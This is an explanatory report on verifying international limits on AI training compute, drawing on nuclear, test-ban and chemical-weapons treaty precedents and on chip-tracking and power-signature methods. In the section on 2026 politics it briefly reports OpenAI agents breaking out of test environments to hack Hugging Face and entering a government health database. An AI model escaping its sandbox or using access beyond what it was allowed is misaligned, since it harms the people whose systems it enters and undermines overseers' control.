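# International verification of AI agreements with enforcement left to states

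## What it means to separate verification from enforcement

Under several proposals for an international agreement on dangerous AI, an international body would check whether states comply, and the states themselves would decide how to respond to a violation. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is complying and judging that evidence. Enforcement means penalizing a violator or physically stopping the violation, by anything from trade limits to military force. Nuclear arms control already works roughly like this, and most of the AI proposals borrow from it.

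In a hypothetical case, twelve states agree that nobody will train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Two years later, inspectors visit a data centre in one of them, Arland, and conclude from chip logs and electricity records that a training run there used about three times that limit.

Suppose the inspectorate can enforce the limit itself. Its director orders the data centre to shut down, Arland refuses, and people under the director's command cut the power and take the chips away. This might take a few days. But the same body has both judged that the run broke the limit and carried out the penalty, and if its inspectors misread the logs, Arland has nobody else to appeal to.

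If the inspectorate can only report, it instead sends the twelve governments a finding, its stated conclusion about the site, that the run used between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, above the limit of 10²⁶. Arland replies that the logs combine four separate runs, each legal. One government wants to stop selling Arland chips. Another, whose companies make the chips, wants a second inspection first. A third says nothing. The governments may respond within the week or never, and the inspectors have no further role unless somebody sends them back.

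Without an inspectorate, governments have no finding to argue over. A rival of Arland has satellite pictures of a new electricity substation and an intercepted message in which an engineer boasts about the model. (Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing its "national technical means".) The rival's analysts think Arland has probably violated the agreement. Their government can protest, sabotage or bomb the site, or secretly start a forbidden training run of its own. The other ten governments can't tell whether the rival is right, mistaken or looking for a pretext, and Arland would struggle to prove its innocence even if it had complied.

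States can punish Arland whether or not an inspectorate exists. A reporting inspectorate gives all twelve governments the same account of the facts, which none of them wrote.

### Six powers an international body might hold

"Verification" and "enforcement" are coarse words for comparing designs. A body that only counts chips and a body that pronounces a state in breach are both doing verification, and the difference between them matters a good deal to the state. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function, from scientific consensus-building to the distribution of benefits, and the enforcement of standards or restrictions is one of the seven. A scale of powers cuts more finely. In ascending order, a body might be able to:

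1. **Collect data.** Its staff visit sites, read logs and receive declarations from governments. They pass on what they have gathered and draw no conclusion.
2. **State a finding.** They conclude that the Arland run used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this is over the limit.
3. **Certify compliance.** The body formally declares that a state or a facility keeps the rules, or that a violation has ended.
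4. **Recommend a response.** It proposes that members stop selling chips to Arland. They remain free to ignore the proposal.
5. **Authorise a response.** Its decision makes lawful a measure that would otherwise be unlawful, or obliges members to carry the measure out.
6. **Use coercion.** People under its own command shut the site or seize the chips.

Whether inspectors state findings or certify compliance affects who bears the burden of proof. If they only state findings, a state is in good standing until they find a problem. If they issue certificates and others make trade or access depend on them, the state has to satisfy the inspectors first, and even a delay can hurt it. The difference between recommending and authorising is larger, because the power to authorise gives inspectors authority over what governments may do, beyond judging facts.

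In arrangements that separate verification from enforcement, the inspectorate generally only issues certifications or, at most, recommends a response. Others hold the authority and the power to coerce, and the designs differ most over who they are. Under existing treaties, a serious finding can be referred to a political body in which states vote, and the inspectorate has no say in the outcome. In a trade-based design, the inspectorate certifies countries and leaves member states to cut off trade with those that fail. One draft treaty lets member states use force themselves. Advocates of deterrence by mutual sabotage start without an inspectorate and expect shared inspection to develop later.

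The separation still holds if an international body, rather than a single government, authorises a response, provided a different body collected and judged the evidence.

### What there is to inspect

Most proposals would send inspectors to look at computing power, or "compute", and the chips that supply it. A finished AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, but training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips working for weeks, and those are harder to hide. Nvidia's H100, the chip often used as a unit of capacity ("H100-equivalents"), performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that rate would reach Arland's limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and the chips alone would draw some 70 megawatts. A thousand of them would need nearly eight years. An inspectorate that can find the large clusters can therefore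 find most of what it is looking for, at least until better methods let developers train comparable models with less compute.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary of September 2026, also uses a cap on training compute as its example of a rule that signatories could check. It cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), however, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible. He argues that advanced work may be secret, that there are very many users, and that the technology often has both civilian and military uses, spreads fast and can be built into a great many systems. A cap on training avoids some of these problems, since hardly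 any of those users will ever train a leading model, but it does not address secrecy.

The stricter agreements are aimed at the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One feared route to it is intelligence recursion, which many writers call "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Progress would then no longer depend on how fast human researchers work, and an inspectorate or a government might have far less time between the first sign of a violation and its result. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warns of "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards such systems. American official usage can mislead, because the White House now writes "super intelligence" for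 AI of every sort. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that it does so because President Trump dislikes the older name.

The model for many of these proposals is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and the agency can report violations to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member and can authorise military action, although any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto either decision. The Council is the UN's most powerful organ, but it has no army and relies on states to carry out any military action.

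### Two fears

One reason for the division is the fear of a world body that controls both verification and enforcement. Such a body could declare a state or a company in breach and then shut it down, and nobody outside could stop it or show that it was wrong. Both supporters and opponents of coordination on AI share this fear. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) relays Daniel Faggella's remark that there are two terrible extremes, "international tyranny and lock-in" and uncontrollable AI let loose in all directions. President Trump has gone further and called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026).

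The other fear is that rival states will act on suspicion alone, as in the invented case without inspectors. A government that cannot check on its rivals has reason to assume the worst and cheat in turn. The Lowy Institute commentary treats this as the central problem of Cold War arms control. Such a government may also strike first, on evidence that no one else has seen.

### The politics in December 2026

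No inspectorate for AI exists, but in the second half of 2026 company staff, the Security Council, the two leading AI powers and the British government each considered international limits, and some made more progress than others.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted 1,293 names two days later, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the letter as companies. The signatories write that AI firms believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance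 tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

The full text, which thezvi reprints, contains nothing explicit about verification and nothing about who would enforce a slower pace. The "verifiable brake" in Notebookcheck's account is the reporter's phrase. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, separately called for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Other signatories wanted different things, though all of them could accept the text's word "tools". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam says he doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become sprawling, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the laboratories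 designed them voluntarily before the government stepped in.

On 23 September, with France presiding, the Security Council held what Joris de Mooij calls its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

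According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed common standards for testing models and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced models and check whether other states were keeping their commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. In Xinhua's account, neither said who would act on a violation.

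The permanent members disagreed about whether there should be any international structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. According to 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with any dialogue between governments based on consensus, while the French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, the group of large economies. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).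 The American and Russian positions matter to any plan to copy the IAEA's route to the Council, since either government could veto a response.

Two days after that meeting, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The White House and the Chinese State Council published nearly identical wording, which ChinaTechNews quotes, and neither version of these commitments provides for verification or names an enforcer. On the six-step scale, the agreement does not even reach the step of collecting data through a common body, and each government decides what to tell the other.

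The most recent plan is Britain's. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks; and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The third is a form of verification, but it applies to companies. The list does not provide for checking whether governments keep their word, or specify who would respond if a company or government did not. National regulators might fill part of that gap. However, Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI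 regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a law. The target for the Compact is the November 2027 G20 summit, though Burnham conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

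## How nuclear, chemical and test-ban treaties pass a finding to governments

According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), the IAEA has handled more cases of suspected non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. By 2015 its staff had reported eight states to the agency's Board of Governors, which declared six in breach of their agreements (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria) but not Egypt or South Korea. The agency's founders seem to have expected the procedure to be almost automatic. They described it in one paragraph of the Statute, Article XII.C, but Findlay finds that no case has followed the procedure as written.

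### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts and look for signs of anything it has left out. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General".

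Nobody votes at this stage, but the staff have to use considerable judgment, partly because governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. A team for each country also has to combine inspectors' measurements, satellite pictures, published material and intelligence from member states, and the deputy director general for safeguards judges whether the result is credible. In North Korea, the first gap between what the government had declared and what inspectors found was 60 grams of nuclear material, below the agency's technical threshold of 100 grams for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because he suspected that there was more undeclared material and the North Koreans had been evasive from the start. His colleagues agreed only after much debate.

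The Statute requires the Director General to pass the report straight to the Board. In practice he may first write to the government, call in its ambassador or visit its capital. If the state corrects the problem early enough, the Board may receive only an oral report, as it did about Romania in 1992. Since 2003 the secretariat (the Director General and his staff) has not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance". It reports the facts and how confident it is in them, and the Board decides whether to use the word.

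The IAEA's Board consists of thirty-five member governments with one vote each, so governments take part before enforcement begins. For example, the staff may conclude that a building was probably a reactor, and the Board then votes on whether hiding it broke the agreement. The decision needs a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and no member has a veto. The accused state may itself hold a seat, as Iraq did in 1991.

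The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The safeguards agreements only allow it to do so, and it must first give the accused state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The agreements also set a lower threshold, because the Board need only find that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state hasn't diverted material to weapons. A state that keeps inspectors out can therefore lose the vote without proof that it diverted anything. In 1981, ten years before the first declared violation, the Director General told the Board that he could no longer give an assurance that no material had been diverted from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, though he accused neither country of a breach. Both governments accepted extra safeguards under the political pressure that followed, and the Security Council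 never became involved.

Article III.B.4 of the Statute gives the agency a second way to bring a matter to the Council. The agency must notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, whether or not a state has broken its agreement. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when suspicion is strong but the evidence falls short of proof.

The Board can cut off assistance to the state, ask for equipment and material back, and recommend that the General Conference, in which all members sit, suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties would have little effect on a government that had built its plant without the agency's help, and a suspended state might leave both the agency and the NPT. The Board has tended to send such cases to the Security Council instead.

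The fifteen-member Council needs nine votes, and no veto from a permanent member, to make a substantive decision. It may ignore the report, issue a non-binding presidential statement, or adopt a resolution asking the state to cooperate. To order sanctions or authorise force, it has to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. A government can therefore accept the Board's finding that a state broke its agreement and still deny that the situation endangers peace, which is what the Council has to decide.

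Diplomats usually call the Board's report a "referral", a term the agency's lawyers dislike because the Board does not hand the case over. The inspectors continue their work if the state lets them, and the Director General keeps reporting to the Board and often to the Council as well. Once the Council has issued its own orders, he must also report on whether the state obeys them.

### Four referrals, 1993 to 2011

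| Case | Discovery | Board's finding of non-compliance | Referral to the Security Council | Council's first binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, first referral | 1992, after inspections began in May | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | None |
| North Korea, second referral | December 2002 | 12 February 2003 | 12 February 2003 | 14 October 2006 (sanctions) |
| Iran | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 31 July 2006 (order to suspend enrichment); sanctions on 23 December 2006 |
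| Syria | September 2007 (air strike); April 2008 (US briefing) | 9 June 2011 | 9 June 2011 | None |

In February 1993 the Board asked North Korea to allow a special inspection of two undeclared sites where inspectors suspected it had stored nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2 to find it in non-compliance, with China voting against. In May the Council adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to cooperate but did not oblige it to, and China abstained. The United States negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme.

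The freeze broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals from its reactor site and sent the inspectors home, and in January it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. No one could dispute the facts this time, and the Board acted within about seven weeks, by 31 votes to none. The Council then did nothing for more than three years, largely because China opposed action. After North Korea tested missiles in July 2006, the Council passed a resolution restricting missile-related trade, though lawyers disagree about how far it was binding. It imposed sanctions under Chapter VII in October, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

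With Iran, most of the delay came before the referral. An exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and over the next year inspectors established that Iran had long hidden nuclear work. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment during negotiations with France, Germany and Britain, and the Board held off on referring the case. In August 2005 Iran restarted part of the programme. In September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but left open when it would report to the Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, which breaks Article XII.C into numbered steps, notes that the last three can be taken together or one after another. The Board used this flexibility and did not report Iran until February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment work. By then Russia and China, which had abstained in September, were ready to vote in favour. The Council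 issued its first binding order less than six months later.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal weakened badly after the United States left it in 2018, years before the first strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The referral had worked about as well as its designers could have hoped, but it could not make the deal last.

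Syria is the hardest of the four cases to judge. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair al Zour in September 2007, and in April 2008 American officials told the IAEA that it had been a reactor. Syria gave the inspectors little help. The IAEA Board's resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), lists ten reports by the Director General before the one of 24 May 2011, in which he concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor". He called this the agency's best assessment. Crail reported in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* that former officials thought referring a state without definitive proof was new for the agency. One, Mark Fitzpatrick, welcomed it as a precedent for dealing with states that won't cooperate. Another, Bruno Pellaud, thought the case would have been stronger if the agency had first demanded a special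 inspection and Syria had refused.

The Board adopted the resolution by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. Yes votes outnumbered no votes by nearly three to one, as *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) notes, but came from slightly less than half the Board. Supporters argued that after nearly four years of Syrian defiance the credibility of safeguards was at stake. Diplomats from abstaining countries did not directly dispute the technical finding, but objected that it was not definitive and relied on other countries' intelligence. Russia and China voted no. Russia conceded that Syria might have done something wrong, but argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. A week after the vote, the Secretary-General forwarded the file to the Council (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General*, 2011), which took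 no measure on it.

Iran's case and North Korea's second case each took nearly four years to get from discovery to the first binding measure. Iran's spent most of that time with the Board, which was giving diplomacy a chance, while North Korea's spent nearly all of it with the Council, which would not act despite a clear violation. The strength of the evidence therefore explains rather little about what happened after a referral. The positions of the permanent members, each of which has a veto, explain more. Russia and China usually shifted because of something the accused state did next, such as restarting enrichment or exploding a bomb. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is no sign in any of them that a better report alone would have brought a faster response.

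Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found the discrepancy in North Korea in 1992, but the other cases came to light in other ways. Exiles exposed Iran's programme, an air strike and American intelligence brought Syria's to the agency's attention, and North Korea openly broke the agency's seals in 2002. In Iran and Syria, the agency turned accusations by interested parties into findings that other governments could take seriously. That is useful, but a state relying on inspectors alone might not have learned of either programme.

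Findlay charts the Board's votes on non-compliance since 1991 and sees growing politicisation, because support fell with each case, from 28 votes on North Korea in 1993 to 22 on Iran in 2005 and 17 on Syria in 2011. But his chart omits the 2003 vote on North Korea, which drew 31 votes, and the February 2006 vote on Iran, which drew 27, so the decline was less steady than it looks. The case against Syria was also weaker, and a government could have voted against it or abstained for reasons other than politics.

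### The test-ban and chemical weapons treaties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and some have not, but an interim body already runs its monitoring network. The network detects explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Under the treaty text, which the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces, the secretariat processes this data and gives all of it, raw and analysed, to every member. Safeguards agreements, by contrast, generally forbid the IAEA to pass on what it learns. The test-ban secretariat does not say whether anyone broke the treaty. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that states must draw that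 conclusion themselves, with the help of their own satellites and sensors if they have them.

A state that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty's Executive Council of 51 states has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote yes. The inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. They report facts, and the Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the request was an abuse. If it rejects a request as frivolous, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations or temporarily suspend its right to request inspections. The Conference of all the parties can suspend a violator's rights, including the vote and a share in the monitoring data, according to a commentary hosted by FAS, an American research group. Neither body can order sanctions, but the Conference can recommend collective measures to its members or bring the matter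 to the UN. In an urgent case, the Executive Council can go to the UN by itself.

Of the six powers on the scale, this secretariat mostly uses only the first, collecting data. This means no international official can get the verdict wrong or be pressured over it, but governments receive the same measurements without a common account of what they mean. Chalmers and Wingo point out that states differ widely in their ability to interpret the data, and that a government with better evidence may be unwilling to share it or unable to persuade others to trust it. A small country without its own seismologists would have to choose which larger country to believe. The arrangement suits explosions better than it would suit most things. To be 90 per cent confident of evading the network's seismic sensors, a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of explosive, and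 many analysts would agree without help on how to read a clear signal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the IAEA's arrangement. Its secretariat, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, inspects declared sites and must tell the Executive Council of 41 states about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance". The Council decides whether a state has violated the treaty, and decisions of substance need two-thirds of all its members. It can ask the state to correct the problem within a set time and recommend measures to the Conference of all the parties, which can suspend a member's rights and recommend collective measures. The Council must take particularly grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. As with the test ban, anything harsher depends on individual states or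 the Security Council, where Russia could block stronger action over chemical attacks in Syria.

The chemical convention goes further than the other two treaties in letting members demand inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state with as little as twelve hours' notice, and the Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Abstentions therefore help the accuser, whereas under the test ban they help the suspect, because an inspection needs 30 votes to start. No state used the challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years. Accusing another government in public is risky, and the accuser may have facilities that it would rather not open in return.

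### What states let inspectors see

States also decide how much access inspectors get, and that access limits how reliable a finding can be. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets IAEA inspectors into the sites a state has declared. After Iraq was found in 1991 to have hidden a weapons programme from them, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary. Iran agreed to apply it under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021.

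Saudi Arabia is the current test. On 22 July 2026, President Trump announced that the United States and Saudi Arabia had completed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that the agreement could give the kingdom sensitive technology without adequate verification. As an NPT member, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium for civil purposes under inspection, and its energy minister has spoken of developing the entire fuel cycle. But the crown prince has said that the country would build a bomb if Iran did. Saudi Arabia moved to full safeguards only in 2024, after years under an outdated form designed for states with hardly any nuclear material.

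The US-Saudi nuclear deal does not require Saudi Arabia to sign the Additional Protocol. In September the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that other elements in preparation would come close to it, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The text that later went to the Board for approval provides for inspections with two hours' notice if inspectors are already at a site and 24 hours' otherwise, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report of 18 November. The Additional Protocol has the same notice periods, but here they apply only at sites the agreement covers, whereas the Protocol's main purpose was to get inspectors into places that a state had not declared. Saudi Arabia promises to enrich uranium only at covered sites, but the inspectors would have no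 quick way to check this.

Inspectors would still have the special inspection, which any comprehensive safeguards agreement allows. Crail notes that the agency had used it twice by 2011, once in Romania at the government's own request and once in North Korea, which refused. Grossi called the Saudi terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for this particular agreement. He is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, a post for which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, can block him. Even if this did not affect his judgement, it is a problem for an inspectorate when its head depends on large states for his next job. As of early December 2026, American lawmakers had not approved the deal.

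Inspectors can still learn some things without any access. North Korea expelled them for good in 2009, but in November 2026 Grossi told the Board, mainly on the basis of satellite images, that the country had extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Governments have known about the programme for many years but have not been able to stop it.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues in reply that the two technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling these materials controls the weapon, and inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with uses throughout society, and in their view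 it is hard or impossible to contain, especially as developers publish more of it openly. Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and compulsory audits, and set up an international scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Defenders of the comparison would have inspectors visit data centres before a model exists that could be copied. Wasil describes proposals for an agency that would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Afina and Lewis themselves acknowledge that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers.

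Finding a large site does not reveal what happens inside it. Uranium enriched above 90 per cent has few uses outside weapons, but chips look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or serving a legal one to customers.

Afina and Lewis's other objection, made in 2023, has held up less well. They saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Wasil made a related point a year later: the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons before governments founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagreed about AI. By September 2026 the danger of AI was on the Security Council's agenda, but the political half of the objection still holds because the Council's permanent members are split.

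Wasil's main concern is enforcement. The IAEA and the OPCW can inspect, judge evidence and make recommendations, but punishment depends on the large powers, which change their minds (as the United States did over Iran) or protect their friends (as Russia did over Syria). He still sees value in the model, because trusted inspectors gave governments information about Iran that they could not easily have got otherwise. He also thinks an AI agreement need not last for ever. Under the plan he has in mind, states would allow research on the most advanced AI only in one secure international laboratory, and inspectors would look for unauthorised projects elsewhere. The agreement would have to hold until researchers at the laboratory learned how to build these systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The scientific panel that Afina and Lewis prefer could not do the inspectors' job, since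 it would have no way to tell whether a state was keeping a promise.

IAEA safeguards exist chiefly for states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China. Both are among the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and the same five can veto action in the Security Council, so either could block the response to its own violation. Great powers do sometimes accept equal rules. Under the chemical convention, the United States and Russia both destroyed their declared stockpiles while international inspectors watched. But in 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation followed.

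Speed is another problem. The quickest of the four referrals took about seven weeks from discovery to the Board's vote, and the quickest binding response took almost six months more. In the Arland example, a hundred thousand H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days. States could write a faster timetable into a new treaty, as they did in the test ban, which allows 96 hours for a vote and six days for the inspectors to arrive. But the inspectors' first progress report may come as late as 25 days after the vote, which is 29 days after the request and about as long as the chips in the Arland example would need to reach the limit. No state has yet had to meet the test ban's timetable in a real case.

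## What an AI inspectorate could check and what verdict it could give

IAEA inspectors ask whether a state's nuclear declaration is correct and whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts its overview of AI verification from the same two questions. An AI inspectorate would have to check that known data centres were used as their owners say, and that nobody is hiding a large collection of chips elsewhere. The inspectors in Arland faced only the first task, which is easier, because they already knew about the building.

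### Where the chips are

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record every new chip in a registry at the factory and later visit random samples to confirm who has them and where. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines involved. Nobody can build a secret factory for leading chips today, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working for new chips even if states lower the limit on training compute.

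Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Much less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified sites that hold only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones. States would have to declare the other sites when they joined an agreement, and inspectors would need some way to detect any that a state left out.

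The clearest sign of a large data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. In one researcher's test, a classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their detection threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

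How much this gap matters depends on the limit. At the 40 per cent rate assumed for Arland, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which gives whistleblowers and spies some time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has proposed a limit of 10²⁴, which a thousand H100s could reach in 29 days in a building that satellites would probably miss. States will also have reason to lower their limits as training methods improve. An exemption for small sites might not last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that progress in distributed training may let developers combine many small clusters into one large run.

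### What the chips are computing

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the registry, install tamper-evident cameras, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. All of this has precedents in nuclear inspection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect inspectors to visit intensively at first, then return at random, when the operator changes equipment, or when another state demands it.

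Inspectors cannot tell from a visit what the chips have been doing, and the operator could falsify its own logs. One remedy is to keep logs that the operator cannot rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each batch of data that passes, the tap computes a hash, a short string that changes if the data changes and from which nobody can recover the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors can later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them, and they would notice if the operator handed over something else. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors choose records at random and repeat the computation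 on several different trusted machines, so that one compromised machine could not determine the result.

This kind of record could test Arland's claim that the logs combine four separate runs. If inspectors found that each run after the first started from the model the previous run had produced, they could conclude that Arland trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Chip counts and electricity bills could not settle the question, because they would be the same in either case.

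Nobody has yet built such a system at scale. Taps that read the traffic between individual chips would need redesigned hardware, according to Baker and colleagues, while taps further out record less. An operator may also be able to fabricate records of a computation that never took place, and researchers have only partial defences against this. Even genuine records can fail to match, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Baker and colleagues think engineers can fix this by switching to whole-number arithmetic, at least for models in use rather than in training.

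The chips could sign a certificate for each job, which would give inspectors the most detailed view. But chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Hardware flaws might force owners to replace the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think that separate devices such as taps might take as little as several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread.

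### What electricity use can reveal

Training a model and using it (called "inference") put different loads on a chip, so the chip draws power in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) is the early result behind the Lowy Institute's optimism. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and everything else. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models left out of its training data, and scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The easiest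 part of training to recognise was the model update, because the chip draws less power then.

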